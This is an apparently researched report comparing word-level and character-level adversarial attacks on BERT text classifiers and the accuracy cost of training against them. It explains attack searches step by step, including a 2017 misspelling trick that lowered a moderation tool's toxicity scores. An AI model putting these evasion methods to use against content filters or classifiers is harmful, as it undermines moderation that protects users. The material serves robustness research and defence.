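# Accuracy and attack success when language classifiers are trained on word and character attacks

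## Word attacks, character attacks and how their effect is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news stories into world, sports, business and science. Since the late 2010s, researchers have mostly built classifiers by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on labelled examples of the task. Researchers who study attacks usually test them on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

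Language classifiers label ordinary text well but can fail on text that someone has altered on purpose. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a BERT sentiment classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but labels it negative with 100% confidence when "perfect" is replaced with "spotless". Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds it an attack.

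Most attacks on text classifiers change either words or characters. A word attack, sometimes called a token-level attack, is a search for word changes, usually swaps for near-synonyms, that make the classifier err. A character attack is a search for characters to insert, delete, replace or swap to the same end. Training the classifier on such attacks makes them less successful, but it can also reduce accuracy on ordinary text. The size of that reduction differs between word attacks and character attacks.

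### Tokens and embeddings

A neural network computes with numbers, so text has to pass through two steps before the network can use it. First a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments. Then a table supplies an embedding for each token, meaning a list of numbers that represents it (768 numbers in the standard small BERT). Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, write the whole classifier as

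$$f(S) = \hat{f}\big(G(S)\,T\big)$$

where $S$ is the sentence, $G$ the tokenizer, $T$ the table with one row per token, and $\hat{f}$ the network that does the rest. The network has no access to the spelling of a word. It gets rows of $T$ and nothing else.

This is why changing one letter can matter so much. "Terrible" is a common word, so a tokenizer will probably have a single token for it, with an embedding that training has tied closely to bad reviews. If an attacker deletes a letter, "terrble" matches no entry in the vocabulary, though a human reader would still recognize the word. The tokenizer splits it into fragments, perhaps "ter", "rb" and "le" (the exact split depends on the tokenizer), and the network gets three unrelated embeddings instead of one informative embedding. Even crude changes can work. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) describes a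 2017 attack on Perspective, a comment-moderation tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, that lowered toxicity scores by putting a dot or a space between two letters of a toxic word, or by swapping two letters.

A word attack replaces words with correctly spelled near-synonyms, so every token is a normal one and the new word's embedding usually lies close to the old one's. The attack works because the prediction depends mostly on a few words in the sentence, and a near-synonym may not affect it in the same way.

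### One sentence under both attacks

Take "Perfect performance by the actor" again. A word attack would try "spotless", "flawless", "ideal" and so on in the first position, and then perhaps "showing" for "performance". A character attack would try strings like "Perfct performance by the actor" or "Per fect performance by the actor". (The misspelt versions only illustrate the permitted moves; Morris and colleagues ran the word swap.)

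Attacks on longer sentences often need several changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked the review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". Their word attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed the classifier's label.

The standard measure of how much a character attack changes a text is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. In an example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, "Helo" (one deletion), "Hallo" (one replacement) and "Helloo" (one insertion) are all at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2. Swapping two different neighbouring letters counts as two edits by this measure, although several attacks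 treat it as one. A classifier is $k$-robust at a sentence if it gives the same label to every text within edit distance $k$ of it.

Edit distance is of little use for measuring word attacks. Changing "perfect" to "spotless" takes six edits. In a 2024 comparison, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the word attack of Jin and colleagues changed short film-review sentences by about 17 edits on average, compared with about 1.5 for their own proposed character attack. Designers of word attacks therefore limit how many words may change, and require the new word's embedding to be close to the old one's and the two sentences to be similar according to a separate model. These limits are proxies for sameness of meaning, which only people can check. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that changing "she" to "he"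 is not a valid attack on a gender classifier, because the correct label changes too.

### How an attack searches

Morris and colleagues break every attack into four parts: a goal (say, any wrong label), a set of constraints on the altered text, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that decides which changes to try. With the parts separated, a word attack and a character attack can share the same search and differ only in the changes they propose and the constraints they obey. The most common search is greedy and goes like this:

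1. Rank the positions in the text by how much each one affects the prediction.
2. At the highest-ranked position or positions, try the permitted replacements and query the classifier on each result.
3. Keep the replacement that does the most damage to the correct label.
4. Stop if the classifier now errs, or if the budget has run out. Otherwise go on from the altered text.

TextFooler, the word attack of Jin and colleagues, fills in these steps as follows. It needs only the classifier's outputs and no access to its internals. To rank the words it deletes each one in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls,

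$$I_{w} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

with $F_Y(X)$ the score of the correct label $Y$ on the text $X$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ the text without the word $w$. (If the deletion by itself changes the label, the formula adds the rise in the score of the new label.) It skips function words such as "the" and "when". For each remaining word, in order of importance, it collects up to 50 words with nearby embeddings, drops those with a different part of speech, and drops those that make the whole sentence too dissimilar according to a sentence-comparison model. If any surviving candidate makes the classifier err, the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar and ends there. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

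In 2019, this procedure cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews, averaging 20 words, from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed about 17% of the words and used 166 queries per review on average. Much of the drop in accuracy was due to the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random positions, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

Charmer, the character attack of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, follows the same outline but edits one character at a time. A sentence of $l$ characters has $2l+1$ positions for an edit, counting the characters and the gaps before, between and after them. The attack tests each position by putting a space there, or removing the space if there already is one, and measures the loss, which here is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. It keeps the 20 positions with the highest loss, tries every character of the alphabet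 and a deletion at each, and makes the single edit that gives the highest loss. It repeats these steps until the loss reaches zero, when the classifier no longer prefers the right label, or until it has made ten edits (twenty for the longer news texts).

Both attacks also work on models other than BERT. In the 2024 experiments, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked Llama 2-Chat, a chat model Meta released in 2023, which they prompted to classify sentiment. TextFooler succeeded on 85.8% of the film-review sentences and a faster version of Charmer on 95.5%. We found no tests of Charmer on models from 2025 or later.

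A greedy search never reverses a choice, so it may miss a combination of two changes that each look harmless alone. Zang and colleagues used a broader search, particle swarm optimisation, which keeps 60 altered versions of the sentence and moves them towards the best ones found so far. Broader searches need many more queries. When an attack fails with either kind of search, a successful one may still exist, and ruling that out requires a proof of robustness.

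### Training against attacks

Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make its average loss on the training examples small, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace the loss on each example with the worst loss that any allowed change could produce. Adapted to text, their objective is

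$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for a text with correct label $y$, and $\mathcal{S}(x)$ for the set of texts that the attacker may turn $x$ into, such as all texts within edit distance 1 of $x$ or all texts reachable by swapping in listed synonyms. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the texts that the attack finds. Adversarial training alternates between the two, generating new attacks as the model changes.

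If the worst loss were small for every text, no allowed change could fool the classifier on any of them. In practice, the inner step is a search that may miss the worst case, so the guarantee depends on how well the search finds it.

Data augmentation takes less computation than adversarial training. It involves generating altered sentences once, adding them to the training set with their original labels, and training as usual. These examples target the model that existed when they were made, or no model if the alterations were random, and the new model can develop weaknesses that they do not cover. The software of Morris and colleagues supports both methods. Its augmentation command expands the dataset before training begins. Its adversarial training starts on clean text, then replaces every example with an attacked version and periodically regenerates those versions against the current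 model.

Papers sometimes use the term "adversarial training" for what this report calls augmentation. Jin and colleagues use it as the heading for a preliminary experiment in which they collected training examples that had fooled BERT, added them to the original data and trained BERT again from scratch. This raised accuracy under TextFooler on short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%, so the model still misclassified most of the reviews under attack.

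### TRADES

The objective of Mądry and colleagues contains only attacked examples, and so offers no direct way to say how much clean accuracy one is willing to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the objective in two. They start from an identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

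Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that some allowed change carries them across. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean text. The second penalizes changed predictions by comparing the output on the altered text with the output on the original, without using the correct label. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

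Their toy example shows why natural accuracy and robustness may conflict. The inputs lie on a line, and the true label alternates between narrow strips, each as wide as the largest shift an attacker may make. A classifier that has learned every strip makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive is wrong half the time, and no attack can change its output, so its robust error is 50%. TRADES tends towards the second classifier when $\beta$ is very large and towards the first when $\beta$ is very small.

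The trade-off is milder on real data than in the toy example, but it can persist. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 on a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. These 2019 results show how the weight affects image classifiers, but not how much clean accuracy a text classifier would lose.

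### Why the inner search is harder for text

An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can use the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues repeated such small steps from many different starting points and reached similarly high losses each time. They took this as evidence that the inner problem is tractable for images.

Text can't be changed in small steps of that kind, because nothing lies halfway between "perfect" and "spotless", or between "e" and "a". The attacker has to choose among separate candidates, and there are too many to try them all. A 17-word sentence with 50 substitutes for each word has about $10^{29}$ variants. With character edits, the number of texts within edit distance $k$ grows exponentially with $k$. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard even for classifiers with a simple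 convex form, which roughly means that no efficient exact method is likely to exist.

A greedy search cuts the 17-word case to at most 850 replacements plus the ranking queries. This is feasible for testing a model once, but adversarial training must repeat the search many times for every training example. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training slows training more than tenfold even for images, where gradients are available.

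Researchers have reduced the computation needed for adversarial training in two ways. One is to weaken the inner search. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, for example, allowed Charmer only one edit per sentence when they put it inside the TRADES objective. The other is to perturb the embeddings instead of the text. Embeddings are numbers, so gradient steps work on them, but the classifier then trains against points that may correspond to no actual word. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compare several defences of this second kind with data augmentation, which they think covers far too little of the space of possible alterations.

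### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and robust accuracy

Three percentages describe a classifier's performance with and without an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test sentences that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified sentences that an attack causes the classifier to mislabel. Robust accuracy is the share of all test sentences that the classifier labels correctly both before and under the attack. Some papers call robust accuracy "accuracy under attack" or "after-attack accuracy".

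Robust accuracy follows from clean accuracy and the attack success rate. An attack has nothing to do on sentences that the classifier already gets wrong. Of those it gets right, the attack flips a share equal to the ASR, and the rest survive:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

This is equivalent to the identity of Zhang and colleagues. Clean accuracy times ASR is the part of the boundary error that one attack found. A stronger attack may find more, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

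Now take 100 test sentences and two models.

| | Right before the attack | Lost to the attack | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 45 | 50% | 45% |
| Model B | 60 | 18 | 30% | 42% |

Model B has the lower attack success rate but is still less accurate under attack, because it classified fewer texts correctly to begin with. Someone who compares only success rates will pick B, even though it is also far less accurate on ordinary text.

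Robust accuracy can also mislead, and neither it nor clean accuracy means much without the other. If half of the 100 sentences are positive, a program that labels every sentence "positive" has a clean accuracy of 50%, an attack success rate of zero and a robust accuracy of 50%, which is higher than the robust accuracy of either A or B.

The formula closely matches published results. For a classifier of Yelp reviews, Jin and colleagues report 96.0% clean accuracy and a 97.8% success rate for TextFooler. The formula gives an after-attack accuracy of 2.1%, the same figure they report. For BERT on news topics, Li and colleagues report 94.5% clean accuracy and a 79.6% success rate, which should give 19.3%, but they report 19.1%. This gap could arise if the attack ran on a sample of the test set where clean accuracy was slightly lower. It is fairly common to measure clean accuracy and success rate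 on different sets. *GenFighter* (2024), for example, computes clean accuracy on the entire test set and the success rate on the texts that the attack attempted.

### Denominators

Papers calculate attack success rate differently. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) divides successful attacks by correctly classified examples, as this report does. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) does the same, and explains that clean accuracy would otherwise confound the result. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses the term for the difference between accuracy before and after the attack. By that definition, the success rate is 45% for model A and 18% for model B.

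*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports "adversarial accuracy", defined as 100 minus the ASR. This equals robust accuracy only if sentences the model already misclassified also count as successful attacks. If the ASR covers only correctly classified sentences, A scores 50 and B scores 70, which reverses the order of the two models.

Zang and colleagues attacked a sample of 1,000 test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. This is a sound way to estimate the attack success rate, but clean accuracy on such a sample is always 100%. To estimate robust accuracy on the full test set, a reader has to multiply robust accuracy on the sample by the model's real clean accuracy, which was 90.3% for their BERT classifier of film-review sentences.

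### Budgets

The attacker's budget limits how many queries it can make, how many words or characters it can change, how similar the result must be to the original, and which edits are allowed. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* notes that the field had no established protocol in 2023, and it lets attackers query without limit because this is the hardest setting for the defence. In 2021, Li and colleagues instead capped queries at 50 times the number of words, allowed at most 50 substitutes per word, and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. Attacks could change at most 30% of the words in news items and 10% in film reviews, which are much longer. The ranking of attacks can also depend on the budget. *BufferSearch* (2023) proposes a word attack that does several times better than TextFooler when few queries are allowed.

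Attack success can depend heavily on how many edits are allowed. Against the same BERT classifier, which has 92.4% clean accuracy, Charmer succeeds on 64.0% of sentences with one edit and on 100% with up to ten. By the formula, robust accuracy is about 33% with one edit and zero with up to ten.

Rules about which edits are allowed can matter just as much. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a defence from 2020 that maps clusters of similarly spelled words to a shared code before classification. Its designers assumed that an attacker would not change the first or last letter of a word, edit short words or edit the same word twice, and would use only lower-case English letters. Charmer succeeded on 1% of sentences under those rules, and on 98% when only the rule about lower-case letters was lifted.

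## One classifier trained on each kind of attack

The best way to compare the downsides of the two kinds of training is to change only the attack and keep the model, data and objective fixed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this in 2024 with BERT-base, the standard small BERT, which they trained on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. The objective was TRADES, which penalizes the model when an attack changes its output. They generated the altered sentences in one set of runs with Charmer, their own character attack, limited to one edit per sentence, and in the other set with TextGrad, a word attack. Each set had five runs with different random initializations, and each run made one pass through the training data.

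The same paper shows Charmer defeating spelling correctors, and its authors consider adversarial training the more promising defence against character attacks.

### How Charmer picks an edit

Charmer treats insertions, deletions and replacements as a single operation. It first puts a blank marker, shown here as an underscore, between characters and at both ends of the text, so "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_". Replacing a marker with a character is an insertion, replacing a character with a marker is a deletion, and replacing one character with another is a replacement. Charmer then removes the remaining markers. Every text at edit distance 1 can be produced by choosing one position and one character, and some texts can be produced by more than one choice. For example, deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo".

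An SST-2 test sentence has about 214 positions on average, and the alphabet for this dataset has 55 characters. With the marker as a 56th option, there are about 12,000 candidates for a single edit. Charmer tests each position with a space, which takes about 214 queries, then tries all 56 options at the 20 positions it keeps, which takes 1,120. The total is around 1,330 queries, a ninth of the full search.

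Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 positions after trying between 1 and 70. The success rate of a single edit rose with the number of positions, but only slightly beyond 20. Choosing the positions at random gave a much lower success rate, so the test with the space finds places where the classifier is weak.

The resulting edits often look like typos. In sample attacks on the public BERT model, "charming" became "%harming" and "bleak" became "ableak". Inserted punctuation marks were the most common edits across the datasets. When the limit is one edit, Charmer runs the procedure once and returns the most damaging sentence it found, even if that sentence doesn't fool the classifier.

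### How TextGrad uses gradients

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) adapts the gradient steps that work on images to word replacement. Because text can't be changed by small amounts, TextGrad takes small steps in probabilities instead. For each position $i$ in the sentence, $\tilde z_i$ is the probability of changing the token there, and $\tilde u_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing candidate $j$ if a change happens. The $\tilde u_{ij}$ at each position must sum to 1, and the $\tilde z_i$ must sum to at most the budget $k$.

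TextGrad takes its candidate replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words. The candidates are the tokens to which this model assigns the highest probability at each position. TextGrad replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and it discards candidates that are word fragments or antonyms listed in WordNet, a lexical database.

The attack then repeats four steps:

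1. Draw 20 actual sentences at random, using the current probabilities.
2. Compute the loss on each sentence and its gradient with respect to the probabilities.
3. Average the 20 gradients and move the probabilities a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Adjust the probabilities so that they satisfy the limits again.

For the position probabilities, this amounts to

$$g = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \nabla_{\tilde z}\,\ell\big(x^{(r)}\big), \qquad \tilde z \leftarrow \Pi\big(\tilde z - \eta\, g\big)$$

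where $x^{(r)}$ is the $r$-th sampled sentence, $R$ is 20, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the adjustment in step 4. The candidate probabilities follow the same rule. The main part of the loss $\ell$ is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label, cut off at zero, so it reaches zero when the classifier changes its answer. A second part penalizes words that make the sentence less fluent.

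Random sampling has no gradient. Hou and colleagues liken their solution to the straight-through estimator, a standard trick that computes the gradient as if the sampled zeros and ones were the underlying probabilities. One gradient calculation gives information about every candidate at every position, whereas a greedy search needs a separate query for each. But the attacker needs access to the inside of the model, which someone training the model already has.

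Sampling makes the attack much stronger. Against an ordinary BERT on SST-2, TextGrad succeeded on 93.5% of sentences, compared with 90.3% without restarts from new starting points and 78.3% without restarts or sampling. For training, Hou and colleagues reduced the attack from 20 steps to 5 and from ten restarts to one, so the model learns from a weaker attack than the one they test it with.

### Results

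Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the models with Charmer, limited to one edit, and with TextFooler. The ± figures are the spread over the five runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Success rate of Charmer, one edit (%) | Success rate of TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 |
| On Charmer | 87.20 ± 1.34 | 20.34 ± 1.17 | 95.17 ± 1.15 |
| On TextGrad | 80.94 ± 0.60 | 67.34 ± 4.87 | 71.36 ± 3.63 |

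Training on each kind of attack lowered that kind's success rate. Training on Charmer cut the character attack's success rate by more than two thirds but did not change the word attack's. Training on TextGrad cut the word attack's success rate by a quarter.

The paper also concludes that TextGrad training harms robustness to character attacks, because Charmer's success rate rose by 3.3 points, but that rise is smaller than the spread between runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the average of five runs is uncertain by about 2.2 points, so the evidence for a real increase is weak.

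Clean accuracy and success rate together give each model's robust accuracy:

| Training | Robust accuracy, characters (%) | Robust accuracy, words (%) | Most sentences that can resist both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| On Charmer | 69.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| On TextGrad | 26.4 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

These figures are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying averages instead of averaging the products from each run. The error is at most about 0.03 points if the ± figures are standard deviations.

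The TextGrad-trained model has clearly lower robust accuracy against character attacks than the standard model, at 26.4% compared with 33.3%. Most of the difference comes from lower clean accuracy. Even if Charmer's success rate had stayed at 64.0%, robust accuracy would have fallen to 29.1%.

SST-2 has roughly equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, so a program that always answers "positive" is about 50% accurate. Only the Charmer-trained model beats that baseline, and only against single character edits.

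### Resisting both attacks

The share of test sentences that resist both attacks can't exceed the lower of the two robust accuracies, which is shown in the last column of the table. This limit is 39 of the 872 test sentences for the standard model and about 37 for the Charmer-trained model, so training on character attacks did not raise it. For the TextGrad-trained model, the limit is about 202.

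The true shares could be much lower, because the published figures don't show whether the same sentences survived both attacks. If surviving one attack were independent of surviving the other, the TextGrad-trained model would resist both on about 7.6% of sentences, the Charmer-trained model on 3.4% and the standard model on 1.6%. The actual overlap is probably larger than that, since sentences the classifier labels with high confidence should be harder to flip by either method. The limits also assume that the attacks run separately. An attacker who could swap words and change letters in the same sentence would do at least as well, and probably better.

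### What happened during training

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured all three accuracies every 100 training steps. During training with Charmer, clean accuracy and accuracy under the character attack rose throughout, while accuracy under TextFooler did not improve. During training with TextGrad, accuracy under TextFooler rose steadily, but clean accuracy and accuracy under the character attack rose only for about the first 400 steps and then declined.

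The early rise occurs because the model starts out without having learned the task. The later decline suggests that TextGrad training had begun to remove something the model needed for ordinary sentences. Hou and colleagues saw the same pattern over longer training. Clean accuracy on test sentences fell as the number of epochs (passes through the data) increased, while robust accuracy levelled off within two epochs.

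The final figures therefore depend on when training stopped. Stopping earlier would have given the TextGrad-trained model higher clean accuracy but less robustness to word attacks. The Charmer-trained model was still improving when its single epoch ended, so a longer run might have recovered some of its lost accuracy.

### Does character robustness cost less accuracy?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that robustness to character attacks conflicts less with clean accuracy than robustness to word attacks does. In their results, the model trained on Charmer attacks is 6.3 points more accurate on ordinary sentences than the model trained on word attacks. That difference is over four times the larger of the two spreads, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the Charmer-trained model's clean accuracy was still 5.2 points below the standard model's, with errors on ordinary sentences rising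 from 7.6% to 12.8%.

It is uncertain how much of the 5.2 points is due to the attack, because the standard model does not seem to be a matched control. Its row has no spread, and its accuracy and TextFooler success rate are identical to those of the public BERT model distributed with TextAttack, software by Morris and colleagues. The percentages also exactly fit a single model that classifies 806 of 872 sentences correctly, with Charmer flipping 516 of those 806 and TextFooler 767. Neither the paper nor its appendix describes a standard model trained for one epoch under the same conditions, and such a model could have scored above or below 92.4%.

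For word training there is a second estimate. Hou and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 in several ways and measured robust accuracy with each attack limited to about a quarter of the words:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, TextGrad (%) | Robust accuracy, TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.14 | 6.04 | 15.98 |
| On TextFooler | 88.16 | 16.03 | 49.70 |
| On TextGrad | 80.40 | 50.58 | 33.94 |
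| On TextGrad, with TRADES | 81.49 | 55.91 | 35.53 |

With TRADES, training on TextGrad lowered clean accuracy by 11.7 points, close to the 11.5 points in the 2024 comparison. So training on TextGrad does seem to lower clean accuracy by a large amount.

The TextFooler row fits less well with a general difference between word and character attacks. TextFooler is also a word attack, yet training on it lowered clean accuracy by only 5.0 points, about as much as training on Charmer did. Training on TextFooler raised robust accuracy under that attack by 33.7 points, or 6.8 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Training on Charmer raised robust accuracy under Charmer by 36.2 points, or 6.9 for each point lost. The two ratios come from different papers with different baselines and budgets, so they may be close by coincidence. Still, they suggest that the particular attack matters at least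 as much as whether it changes words or characters.

The TextFooler row also shows that a model can look more robust when it is tested with the attack it was trained on. The TextFooler-trained model resisted TextFooler on 49.7% of sentences but TextGrad on only 16.0%. The 2024 comparison tested the Charmer-trained model with Charmer, but it tested the TextGrad-trained model with TextFooler, which was not used in that model's training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report no test of the Charmer-trained model against a different character attack.

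### Unequal budgets

The word attack could also produce far more texts than the character attack. A single character edit gives about 12,000 candidate texts for an average sentence, while a word attack that can replace 5 words out of 20, with 50 candidates for each, gives about five trillion. Training a model to give the same answer across a much larger set of texts would probably reduce its accuracy more, whether the edits change words or characters.

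The tests were unequal in the same way. Charmer could make one edit, while TextFooler's default settings put no cap on the share of words it may replace. Hou and colleagues measured how its success rate depends on such a cap, using their own standard BERT:

| Share of words that may change | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of TextFooler (%) | 14.6 | 42.7 | 62.8 | 75.4 | 82.8 | 86.7 |
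| Success rate of TextGrad (%) | 31.6 | 56.8 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 93.5 | 95.8 |

One character edit by Charmer fools the standard model on 64.0% of sentences. TextFooler, a word attack, is about as strong when it can change up to 15% of the words, or three words in a sentence of 20. A fairer comparison would train and test against attacks of matched strength. It would also vary $\beta$, the weight that TRADES puts on robustness, because a single setting for each attack gives only one point on each trade-off curve. The 2024 paper does not state its value of $\beta$.

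Another possible reason that training on TextGrad lowers accuracy more is that many of its substitutions change what the sentence means. In one sample attack on the public BERT model, it replaced "charming" with "dangerous" in a positive review. TRADES then penalizes the model for responding to the difference, which teaches it to ignore words that it needs. In a small check by Hou and colleagues, human readers gave fewer than half of the altered sentences the original label. If this explanation is right, training on a word attack that preserved meaning better would lower accuracy less. Character edits can also change the meaning when they turn one word into another. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which trains the text encoder of the image-and-text model CLIP on character attacks, describes a rule from 2024 that forbids edits that create new English words, but Charmer has no such rule.

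It is also unclear how well the Charmer-trained model would withstand more than one edit, because the 2024 paper gives no results for such an attack. An attacker who can make two or three edits is much stronger, since Charmer needed only about 2.3 edits on average where a single edit failed to fool the standard model. A brief search found no replication on BERT from 2025 or 2026 and no test that allowed more edits, though one may exist.

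The closest later evidence on attacks that make more edits is for a different kind of network. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) reports proofs for convolutional networks that read text one character at a time and classify news by topic. For 38.8% of test texts, the classification was correct and provably could not be changed by a single character edit. For two edits, the share was 13.9%.

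## Experiments that train on word attacks

BERT lost 11 to 12 points of clean accuracy when trained on TextGrad attacks, an unusually large loss for training on a word attack. In most other experiments the loss was three points or less, and in a few of them clean accuracy rose. The experiments differ in how much the attack may change, where it gets its substitute words, and how many attacked sentences the training data includes.

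### How A2T makes word attacks cheap enough for training

TextFooler is too slow to run repeatedly on thousands of training sentences. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces A2T ("Attacking to Training"), a training procedure that uses a faster attack with the same greedy approach as TextFooler.

Most of the saving comes from the way A2T ranks words. TextFooler's deletion test needs one query per word, so a 200-word review takes about 200 queries before the attack has tried a single replacement. A2T ranks all the words at once with the gradient of the loss:

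$$I_i = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \big\rVert$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$. A large gradient means that a small shift in that embedding would change the loss a lot, so the word is a good one to replace. If the tokenizer splits the word, A2T averages over the fragments. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for the whole text.

A2T then works down the ranking and tries up to 20 substitutes for each word, taken from a counter-fitted embedding. Ordinary word embeddings put words close together when they occur in similar contexts, which makes "good" a neighbour of "bad". Counter-fitting moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. A word's neighbours never change, so A2T looks them up once and stores them.

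A variant, A2T-MLM, asks a masked language model for substitutes instead. Its suggestions fit the surrounding sentence better, but they may mean something else.

Both versions change at most 10% of the words, require each substitute to have the same part of speech as the word it replaces, and reject sentences that differ too much from the original. TextFooler does this last check with a sentence encoder that can take up 9 GB of GPU memory, while A2T uses DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. In a timing test, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, TextFooler with gradient ranking took 8,760, and A2T took 5,988, about a third of TextFooler's time.

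Training starts with one epoch on clean text. Before each of three further epochs, A2T attacks a fixed share of the training examples, using the current model and at most 200 queries per example. If an attack fails, it moves on to another example. The model then trains on clean and attacked text together:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L\big(\theta, A(\theta,x,y), y\big)\Big]$$

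where $A(\theta,x,y)$ is the attacked text. Yoo and Qi set $\alpha$ to 1, so both losses count equally. Mądry and colleagues regenerate their attacks for every small batch of examples. A2T does so once per epoch, because the attack's helper models and the classifier in training would not fit on one GPU together.

### What A2T did to accuracy and attack success

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's design and more pretraining. They used long film reviews (IMDB), single sentences from film reviews (MR), reviews of businesses (Yelp) and sentence pairs in which the first may imply the second, contradict it or do neither (SNLI). They trained each model three times. Clean accuracy in per cent came out as follows:

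| Dataset | BERT, standard | BERT, A2T | BERT, A2T-MLM | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, A2T | RoBERTa, A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.97 | 94.49 | 93.05 | 95.26 | 95.57 | 94.71 |
| MR | 85.40 | 85.61 | 83.80 | 87.52 | 88.03 | 86.49 |
| Yelp | 96.34 | 96.68 | 95.85 | 97.26 | 97.45 | 96.84 |
| SNLI | 90.29 | 90.16 | 87.87 | 91.56 | 91.16 | 88.56 |

A2T raised clean accuracy on all three review datasets, by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and lowered it slightly on SNLI. The gains on MR mean little because its test set has only about 1,000 sentences, so 0.2 points is about two sentences. The gains on IMDB and Yelp were measured on 25,000 and 38,000 test reviews and are more likely to be real, though the published figures don't show how much results varied between runs.

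Training on A2T-MLM lowered accuracy in all eight cases, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The ranking, search and training schedule are the same as for A2T, so the loss must come from the substitutes. Yoo and Qi think the masked model often proposes words that change the correct label, which would train the classifier on wrong labels. A2T-MLM is also the stronger attack, which complicates the comparison. It fooled the standard BERT on 76.6% of IMDB reviews, compared with 42.9% for A2T.

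For the BERT models, the attack success rates in per cent were:

| Dataset | A2T attack, standard model | A2T attack, A2T-trained model | TextFooler, standard model | TextFooler, A2T-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9 | 12.7 | 85.0 | 66.0 |
| MR | 20.9 | 13.2 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Yelp | 25.4 | 11.5 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| SNLI | 53.3 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 92.2 |

Training on a mild attack raised clean accuracy and cut that attack's success by 37% to 71%. Against TextFooler, which has looser limits, the training helped noticeably only on IMDB.

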